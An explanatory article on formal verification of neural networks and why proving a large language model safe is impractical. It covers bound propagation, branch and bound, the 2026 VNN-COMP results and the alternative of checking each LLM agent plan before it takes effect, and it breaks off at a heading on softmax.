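# Formal verification of large language models: why proving the model safe is impractical, and how its outputs are checked instead

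## What would it mean to formally verify a large language model?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case within a stated range. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. Engineers have used formal verification on circuits, network protocols and compilers, where a rare error can be expensive. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a mathematical function running on a computer, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone could prove that it always behaves safely.

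No known method provides that proof for the general behaviour of a large language model. Engineers are nevertheless connecting these models to robots, vehicles and industrial plants. These are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, and a mistake in one can injure someone. Engineers usually check each plan or action the model produces before it takes effect. This is much easier than verifying the model, and it provides a different guarantee.

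### Proof and testing

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs to a typical verification tool: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. ("Model" here means a mathematical description, not a language model.) The tool returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of events that violates the property.

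*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example in which the system is the function f(x) = x. The specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs (x lies within 0.1 of 1), and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output (it is at least 1). The property is false because the counterexample x = 0.99 meets the precondition but gives an output of 0.99.

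Testing works differently. A tester runs the system on selected inputs and looks at the results, and the trouble is what happens between the selected inputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny network that takes two numbers, a and b, and computes

0.07 + 0.24·r(0.33a + 0.2b) + 0.84·r(−0.1a + 1.13b) + 0.97·r(1.03a − 1.03b)

where r leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For the inputs 3 and 2 the network returns 3.049. For 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. Anyone looking at those three results would guess that the network returns, roughly, the larger of its two inputs.

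It does not. Every term after the 0.07 is zero or positive, so the output is never below 0.07. Given −5 and −3, the network should return something near −3, but it returns 0.07. The three tests missed this because they all used positive numbers. The argument that the output is at least 0.07 is itself a small formal verification, since it proves a property for infinitely many pairs of inputs without running the network.

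The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can reveal bugs very effectively but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof.

Proving even ordinary software correct takes a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on checking the results of unverified programs, cites a compiler optimisation of 1,000 lines whose proof ran to 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. Operating systems, web browsers and banking systems mostly have no such proof. It is therefore not unusual for a language model to lack one, although the work involved is not the only reason.

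A proof also covers only what the specification states. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. People verify narrower properties of image classifiers, for instance that small changes to a given picture leave the answer unchanged. A claim that a network is verified is incomplete unless it specifies the property and the range of inputs.

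The program that looks for the proof is a verifier, and two words describe how far to trust it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or refutes the property. (Usage varies a little: *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.)

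Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows a verifier three answers, "holds", "violated" and "unknown", and a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Many practical verifiers can settle some cases but are not complete. Bound propagation, for example, computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's values cannot exceed. These limits prove the property if they are tight enough. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

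A false "holds" is dangerous, while an "unknown" is only inconvenient. Even a method that is sound in theory can produce a false "holds" if its implementation has a bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to catch such a bug by finding a counterexample to a property that the verifier has reported as proved.

### From tokens to a moving robot

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it computes depends on its parameters, the learned numbers inside the network. Bollig's example has thirteen parameters, while large language models have billions.

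Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software around the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is finished. Developers can remove the randomness by having the software always take the most probable token.

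Both the tokens and the sampling affect what anyone could prove. If prompts have a maximum length, their number is finite, so exhaustive testing is possible in principle. It is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens.

Sampling causes a subtler problem because softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero. Every token therefore gets a nonzero probability, and any finite text has some chance of appearing. Rounding, or a rule that discards unlikely tokens, can reduce that chance to exactly zero. Without these exceptions, the claim "the model never produces this text" is false for every finite text. A provable claim would have to be about something else, such as an upper limit on the text's probability, or the output when the software always picks the most probable token.

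A language model produces only text, but other software can act on that text. Developers tell the model which commands, known as tool calls, are available and how to format them. Their software finds any tool calls in the output, carries them out and returns the results to the model as more text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM agent" to mean a system in which a language model selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions, and defines a plan as a finite sequence of such actions. Another program can inspect a plan before the software acts on it, because the plan is still just data.

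Suppose a language model writes the plans for a warehouse delivery robot, and the warehouse has one firm rule: the robot must not enter the loading bay until the forklift is confirmed parked. When a worker asks for a crate to be taken to the bay, the model might produce a plan in which the robot drives to the bay door, requests the forklift's status, waits for confirmation that it is parked, enters, and sets the crate down. It might also produce a plan with the same five steps, except that the robot enters before requesting the status. The second plan breaks the rule, even though it reads as fluently as the first.

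### Two different claims

Someone who wants assurance about this robot could try to establish either of two statements.

Direct verification aims to prove that the model's output satisfies a specification for every input in a given set. In symbols, M(x) satisfies φ for all x in X, where M is the language model, X is the set of inputs and φ is the specification.

Output checking aims at: *this output satisfies the property.* In symbols, with π for one particular plan, π satisfies φ.

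For the robot, X might contain every request of up to 200 words combined with every possible set of sensor readings. Direct verification would require proving that a model with billions of parameters turns each of those inputs into a plan that puts the confirmation before the entry. Output checking only requires a few lines of code to test whether the steps are in that order in a single five-step plan. This check does not involve the language model, so it would also work on a plan that a shift supervisor typed by hand.

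An output can therefore pass its check even if the model would fail verification. Suppose the model gets the order wrong for one request in a thousand. The direct claim is then false, so it cannot be proved. The other 999 plans still obey the rule, and a checker can confirm this for each of them as it arrives.

If engineers connect the checker so that no plan reaches the motors without passing it, then every plan the robot carries out obeys the rule, whatever the worker asked for and however badly the model performed. This guarantee again covers every case, but it now applies to the whole robot. Proving it requires showing that the checker is sound and that no plan can bypass it, which is feasible because the checker and the connections around it are small enough to verify.

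However, this arrangement does not make the model produce acceptable plans. If the model always put the steps in the wrong order, the robot would never break the rule, but it would never deliver a crate either. To know in advance that every plan for the inputs in X will pass the checker, the warehouse would need a proof of the direct claim.

Computer scientists knew this trade-off long before language models. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) credits Manuel Blum and his co-authors with the idea, in the 1980s, of checking a program's correctness one input at a time instead of proving the whole program correct. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* illustrates the idea with sorting. An unverified program receives a list of numbers and returns the sorted list, along with a record of where each number stood in the original. A separate validator confirms that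 the new list is in order, that the record uses every original position exactly once, and that each number matches the one at its recorded position. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the list. The validator has been formally verified, and it can check the results of any sorting program that supplies such a record. Unlike a classical proof, which covers every possible execution, this method validates only the runs that occur.

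*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) applies the idea to machine learning, with AI systems that deliver a checkable certificate with each result. *VeriPlan* (2025) uses a model checker to check plans from a language model that helps people with everyday planning. A model checker searches all reachable states of a finite description of a system for a violation of a specification. Rules about the order of events, such as the loading-bay rule, are usually written in a formal language called temporal logic. Some participants in the VeriPlan study described the checker as a "safety net".

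Checking the robot's plan, however, establishes less than checking a sorted list. The validator's conditions cover everything anyone wants from a sorted list, so a list that passes is correct. The loading-bay rule covers only one of the warehouse's requirements, so a plan to drive in circles would pass, as would an empty plan. The rule also requires that the forklift be *confirmed* parked, because a checker can look for a confirmation in a plan or a message log. The checker can't establish whether the forklift has actually stopped, which depends on sensors and people.

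### Proofs by language models, and proofs about the software that runs them

Much of the recent work that mentions both language models and formal verification is about using the models to write specifications and proofs for ordinary programs, not about verifying the models themselves. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), for example, evaluates six models on writing specifications. One difficulty it deals with is that a verification attempt can fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover is too weak, and the two failures look alike from the outside. The survey by Dantas and colleagues includes several tools that use language models to help prove properties of code.

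In all this work, the proofs are about a program, and the language model helps write them. If the model writes a faulty proof, a sound proof checker rejects it, much as the robot's checker rejects a faulty plan. However many proofs are accepted, they don't verify the model itself or show how it will respond to the next request.

The other source of confusion is the inference software, the code that loads a model's parameters and carries out the arithmetic. Engineers could in principle prove that this code does the arithmetic exactly as specified. Such a proof would be useful because it would show that the computer correctly computes the function the parameters define, but it would not show whether that function puts the robot in front of a moving forklift.

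The two kinds of proof depend on each other. A verifier usually reasons about a network in idealised arithmetic, while a real computer rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, starting from 10¹⁶, adding 1 and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ first and then adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits discrepancies between full-precision networks and their deployed versions, and reports that these discrepancies provably mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. A proof about a network's parameters therefore applies to the deployed network only if it also accounts for the arithmetic of the computer running it.

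## How are neural networks verified, and how large can they be?

Verifiers exist for neural networks, though mostly for ones far smaller than language models. Almost all of them try to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) that a verifier does this by searching for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output lacks the property. If it can show that there isn't one, it has proved the property.

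The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For a small number ε, a network is locally robust at a correctly classified picture if it gives the same answer for every picture whose colour values all lie within ε of the original's. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each value can change by up to one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

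A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can stay where it is or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible pictures, so nobody can test them all. A proof of local robustness covers all of them, but only for variations of that one picture, so a different photograph of the same dog needs its own proof.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Much of the research concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the function r from the earlier example, which turns negative numbers into zero. Bollig gives a network of three such units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

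max(x₁, x₂) = r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂) − r(−x₂)

For any particular input, each unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, the first two units are on and the third is off, so the formula reduces to (x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₁. Once we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. Verification is hard because there can be so many on–off patterns. Three units have at most 8 patterns, while 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

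A well-designed verifier can skip most of these patterns on many networks, but probably not on every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. (Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists.) A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

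The proof translates 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "a or not b or c", add the unit

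r(b − a − c)

The clause is false only when b is 1 and the other two are 0. The unit outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The network has one such unit for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus the sum of these units. This output reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

However, an input could also be 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To exclude such values, add two more units for each variable:

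r(a) − r(2a − 1)

This expression is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between (at 0.5 it is 0.5). The second output is the sum of these expressions over all the variables, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

The verifier must then prove that no input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. Any counterexample is an assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula, and a proof means that no such assignment exists. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which probably no program can do.

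This result concerns the worst case, and many individual networks are easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen tools in the competition settled all 100, and the best often needed less than a second.

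### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation takes the least computation of any way to prove something about all the inputs in a region. It computes, for each unit, an interval that must contain the unit's value. The specification gives the intervals for the inputs. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, the method uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the upper limit. For a ReLU, it applies the ReLU function to both ends of the interval. The method works layer by layer, and the intervals at the last layer bound the network's output.

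The intervals are sound, since they always contain the true values, but they are often far too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z = y₁ + y₂

Both y₁ and y₂ can be anything from −2 to 2. Adding the two intervals gives a range of −4 to 4 for z.

But z can't be 4. Both y₁ and y₂ would have to be 2, but y₁ is 2 only if x₂ is 1, and y₂ is 2 only if x₂ is −1. The method doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same x₂. z is actually 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

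This error tends to grow from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured it incidentally when they divided a verifier's work between two graphics processors (GPUs) and used intervals for some inner layers to reduce communication. The final bounds hardly changed for a network with two layers of 256 units, but they changed by about 4 to 6 for a four-layer network from a public benchmark and by more than 700 for a six-layer one. The bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose would rarely prove anything useful.

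### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN avoids much of this loss by tracking how each value depends on the original inputs. It bounds the network's output with two linear formulas in the inputs instead of two numbers. One formula is never above the output, and the other is never below it. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each value with its formula in terms of the layer before.

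In the example, CROWN starts with z = y₁ + y₂ and substitutes the formulas for y₁ and y₂:

z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, and the method gets the exact range of −2 to 2.

The example has no ReLU units, which is why the answer is exact. A ReLU's graph has a bend at zero, so no single linear formula describes it on both sides. If a unit's sum is never negative in the region, the unit is always on and the method can leave the sum as it is. If the sum is never positive, the unit always gives zero. The difficult case is a unit whose sum lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, because it is on for some inputs and off for others. Such a unit is called unstable. For a sum y, CROWN traps it between two straight lines:

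λy ≤ r(y) ≤ u(y − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through zero, and its slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

To see what this costs, add two ReLU units to the example and let the output be

t = r(y₁) + r(y₂)

Suppose we want to prove that t never exceeds 2.5. The claim is true, because the largest value t can take is 2. Intervals put each unit between 0 and 2, so they only show that t is at most 4. For linear bounds, l is −2 and u is 2, and the upper line for each unit is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

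t ≤ y₁/2 + 1 + y₂/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

Since x₁ is at most 1, t is at most 3. This is better than 4, but it does not prove the claim, so the answer is "unknown".

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope λ of each unstable unit in search of the tightest limit. That wouldn't help here, because an upper limit on t uses only the upper lines, which don't depend on λ.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each one, a method called branch and bound. Verifiers often split on an unstable unit, with one case for the inputs that turn it on and another for those that turn it off. The unit is linear within each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it.

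Split the example on y₁. If y₁ is negative, the first unit gives zero, and

t ≤ y₂/2 + 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

which is at most 2. That settles the first case. If y₁ is zero or more, the first unit gives y₁ itself, and

t ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1

which can still be as large as 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on y₂. If y₂ is also zero or more, t is y₁ + y₂, which is 2x₁ and at most 2. If y₂ is negative, t is just y₁, which is at most 2 as well. The three remaining cases cover every input, and the limit is 2 in each of them, so t never exceeds 2.5.

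If the claim had been that t never exceeds 1.5, no amount of splitting would have proved it, because the input (1, 1) gives t = 2. Verifiers usually look for such counterexamples first by trying some promising inputs.

Splitting the units of a ReLU network is a complete method, meaning that it always gives an answer if given enough time, because nothing is left to approximate once every unit is fixed. However, each split can double the number of cases, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. Verifiers can also divide the input region into smaller pieces, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

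The tool α,β-CROWN combines all these steps. Its β part adds the condition behind each split (such as "y₁ is at least zero") to the linear bounds, so the tool doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every case. As a result, it can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a GPU, but this takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing its linear bounds for 2,048 inputs at a time needed almost 27 gigabytes.

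### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In July 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools. In the previous year eight teams entered and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark. The 2026 competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and a smaller track had 245 more instances. Many, but not all, of the properties were forms of local robustness. One benchmark tested whether a network's predicted settings for a power grid could break the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. Another involved networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will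 last.

The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total for the main track.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344. It had also won in 2025, and in every year from 2021 to 2024. It settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,279. Its two developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and it combines several of the same techniques. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the previous year, compute linear bounds on GPUs and use branch and bound.

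The results also give some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, including α-CROWN, without splitting. It settled 1,551 of the main track's instances, less than half the winner's total, though it ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the gap. On one benchmark of malware classifiers, it settled 149 of 150 instances, so splitting was hardly necessary there. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for collision avoidance, it proved 54 properties, while the winner proved 139.

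### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The networks in the main track range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. This table gives the winner's results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
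| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. When researchers first verified properties of these networks, some proofs took days and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 instances, and three tools settled them all. Each proof still covers only a single piece of advice from the network, not a whole flight.

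VGGNet16 is an image classifier about ten thousand times larger, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Vibecheck proved 16, and two other tools proved 15 each. Some instances allowed only one pixel of the picture to change, while others allowed all 150,528 colour values to change. These results are the best evidence that verification can work on networks with more than a hundred million parameters.

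This result supports only a limited conclusion, though, because the benchmark's description gives the number of values that can change but not how far each can move. If the values move very little, nearly all the ReLU units stay on or stay off, and linear bounds are almost exact however many parameters there are. The winner settled several of these instances in about nine seconds each, which suggests that they needed little splitting. The eighteen instances are also a small sample and provide no evidence about larger changes to the pictures.

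The vision transformers were much harder to verify, although they had fewer than a thousandth as many parameters. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and a vision transformer applies the same design to patches of a picture. The benchmark's designers simplified their two networks by using only two and three layers, with three attention heads each (the parts that combine information from different patches), and by replacing one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Even with these simplifications, the winner proved local robustness for only 123 of 200 pictures, with changes of at most 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per picture.

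One reason is that a transformer multiplies computed values together and applies functions such as softmax, which are curved everywhere instead of having a single bend. A verifier has to approximate these operations. But the designers also removed every picture that simple linear bounds could settle and those for which they found a counterexample. The 123 successes are therefore out of 200 pictures chosen to be hard, and a random selection would have given a higher rate.

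Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 pictures, far more than the winner's 123. The competition report doesn't explain this result. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. False proofs are also hard to detect on the vision transformer benchmark because its designers removed the pictures with known counterexamples, a problem they warn about. ACT's proofs could still be genuine, but 123 is the safer figure.

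The Relusplitter benchmark gives more direct evidence that size is not the main factor in how hard a network is to verify. It takes a network and a property and produces a new network that computes the same function but has more unstable ReLU units. Whether the property holds does not change, but it is harder to prove. Conversely, a large network can be easy to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 instances.

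### Networks trained to be verified

Developers can also make verification easier through certified training, which trains a network to give answers that are both correct and easy to prove robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used recent certified training methods to train six image classifiers. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

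Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Together they used almost 35 days of computing time without giving an answer. The timeout rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% depending on the network.

Two of the networks had the same design and the same task, with changes of up to 2/255, but one was wider. The wider network classified more ordinary pictures correctly, 85.4% against 83.5%, but the verifier could prove only 60.3% of its answers both correct and robust, against 66.0% for the narrower network. The verifier also timed out more than twice as often on the wider network, so that network may be robust on some of the pictures for which the verifier found no proof.

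Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38, Vibecheck settled 33, and no other tool settled more than 20. These networks are small by current standards and were trained to be provable, but verification still limits how many guarantees their developers can offer.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect in the main track. The counts were:

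| Tool | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The figures include false proofs as well as cases in which a tool reported a counterexample but supplied an invalid one or none at all. Agate's developer, for example, blames a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples his tool had found. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network once, but there is no such simple check for a false proof.

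The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample and accept it if it violates the property. If no tool finds a counterexample, a reported proof counts as correct. A tool can therefore earn points for a guess. SobolBox tests many inputs and reports "holds" if the resulting outputs stay well within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but it still got full marks on two benchmarks, including the lattice networks.

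Rounding also complicates the comparison. Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance, so they could count both a proof and a refutation of the same property as right. Now the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers don't count it against a tool that claimed a proof.

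Some benchmarks, including the 3-SAT networks, have known answers, so researchers can catch a false proof directly. For the rest, Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to supply a written proof whenever it reports that a property holds. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof, so no one would have to trust the verifier that produced it.

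## Why do these methods not scale to a large language model?

The usual explanation is that language models are too big. Gerke reports in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* that Mistral Large 4, the largest language model so far from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters. That is more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2026 competition's main track, and about 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Mistral plans to publish the parameters from the end of October 2026, so anyone with enough hardware could then try to verify the model.

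The gap is enormous, but these ratios are a rough guide. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 49 billion of its parameters at a time, which is some 355 times VGGNet16's total. (A verifier can't simply ignore the rest, because it has to cover a whole set of inputs, and different inputs can bring different parameters into use.)

The competition's rules also keep its networks small. Ladner and colleagues ran the tools on machines whose largest graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory, and the time limits for a benchmark could total at most six hours. A network with a trillion parameters takes up four terabytes at four bytes per parameter, so nobody could have entered one, whether or not the methods would work on it.

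### A billion weights on one graphics processor

The very wide network that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested was much larger than the competition's networks. It has 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLU units and a single output, for a total of about 1.07 billion weights, nearly eight times VGGNet16's parameter count. Its linear bounds needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one GPU. The researchers then used tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights and the related calculations between GPUs, and the bounds needed 13.5 gigabytes on each of two GPUs.

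A billion parameters is therefore not a barrier in itself, but this network's shape makes it unusually easy to analyze. Each hidden unit adds up inputs that vary independently, so its interval is exact, and the method approximates only once, at the ReLU units. In a deeper network, each layer's bounds depend on the approximations made in earlier layers. The experiment also measured only memory, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything.

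Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried a second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU permanently stores only a share of every layer. Just before using a layer, a GPU collects the missing parts from the others, and it discards them afterwards. For a network with d layers of h units each, spread over P GPUs, they estimate that each GPU must hold about

h²(d/P + 1 + C)

numbers. Here h² is the number of weights in one layer, the 1 stands for the layer currently in use, and C is the number of equally large tables of coefficients that CROWN needs at once. A single GPU working alone would need h²(d + C).

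If C is 2 and the network has 100 layers, one GPU would need enough memory for 102 layers' worth of numbers, while each of 100 GPUs would need enough for only 4. This is an extrapolation, since the study used two GPUs and at most eight layers. In those tests, the technique reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks, and the formula only roughly predicted the savings. Still, it suggests that a network's total number of parameters need not determine whether a verifier can compute linear bounds for it.

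Branch and bound has a different memory problem. α-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for the ReLU units, with a separate copy for each case it processes at once. For a six-layer network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes filled about 1.5 gigabytes with 4,096 cases at once. Verifying one of the competition's vision transformers, which has 0.3 megabytes of weights, took about a gigabyte of memory. Sharing out the weights saves almost nothing here, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest sharing out the slopes next.

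These are engineering limits. A verifier can save memory by handling fewer cases at a time (512 cases needed about 212 megabytes), and better software or more hardware could help further, but the total number of cases would stay the same.

### What depth does to the bounds

When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some inner layers, the lower limits changed by up to 5.64 on a four-layer network and up to 792 on a six-layer one.

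That is a 140-fold increase from two extra layers, but two networks with different weights are too few to establish a rate of growth. The figures also compare one set of bounds with another, not with the network's true range, so they measure how much using intervals loosens the bounds. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used full sharding, which leaves the calculation unchanged, the bounds matched the single-GPU bounds exactly on every network in that test.

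The result does show that the computation saved by using intervals isn't worth the lost precision in a deep network. Each layer multiplies the interval widths by a factor that depends on the absolute size of its weights. If the factor were 3, a hundred layers would multiply the widths by about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Linear bounds loosen with depth too, but this experiment doesn't measure how quickly.

### Products in attention

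Language models also contain calculations that are hard to bound at any size. The most important is attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

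(v₁ exp(s₁) + v₂ exp(s₂) + …) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies an unknown value by a fixed parameter. In attention, both the query and the key depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound the product of two unknowns.

The number of these products grows with the square of the text's length, because n tokens have up to n² scores. If the queries have 512 entries in total, each layer needs about 200,000 products for a 20-token sentence and about 500 million for a 1,000-token prompt. A model that uses only earlier tokens needs about half as many. The longer prompt is much harder to verify, although the parameters are the same.

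Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs a linear formula that is never below xy. Two natural choices are

xy ≤ x − y + 1
xy ≤ −x + y + 1

When x is 1 and y is −1, the true product is −1. The second formula gives −1, but the first gives 3. When x is −1 and y is 1, the results are reversed. Taking the smaller of the two would be best, but the result would no longer be a single linear formula, and the number of combinations would grow exponentially as the verifier worked through the network.

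Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way round this. The smaller of two numbers a and b is

a − r(a − b)

where r is the ReLU function, and verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU with a straight line. Replacing r(a − b) with α(a − b), for any α from 0 to 1, gives a valid linear formula that mixes the two originals. In the example, α = 0 gives the first formula, α = 1 gives the second, and α = ½ gives the constant 1. Their verifier adjusts α for every product, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

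They tested the new method on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 140 problems for each. In each problem, the verifier looked for the largest distance within which it could prove that moving one word's numerical representation would not change the answer. With one layer, the new method did about as well as an earlier one that always uses the first formula, but with six layers it proved robustness for distances up to 3.6 times as large. This suggests that the looseness in the bounds on products accumulates with depth.

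On one of the two sets of reviews, the improved method's average search on a six-layer transformer took 973 seconds, compared with 11 for the earlier method. That is fast enough for research, and Liu and colleagues expect the method to work on more complex models.

These transformers are also much bigger than the competition's. The dimensions of the six-layer models imply roughly 9 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers, so Mistral Large 4 is larger by a factor closer to a hundred thousand than to 13 million. However, these transformers classify a text in a single pass and don't write anything.

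They also leave out the part of layer normalisation that divides a token's values by a measure of their spread. Because the spread depends on the input, the verifier would again have to handle an operation on two unknowns. Kaulen and colleagues report that the vision transformer benchmark replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers once training is over.

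### Softmax

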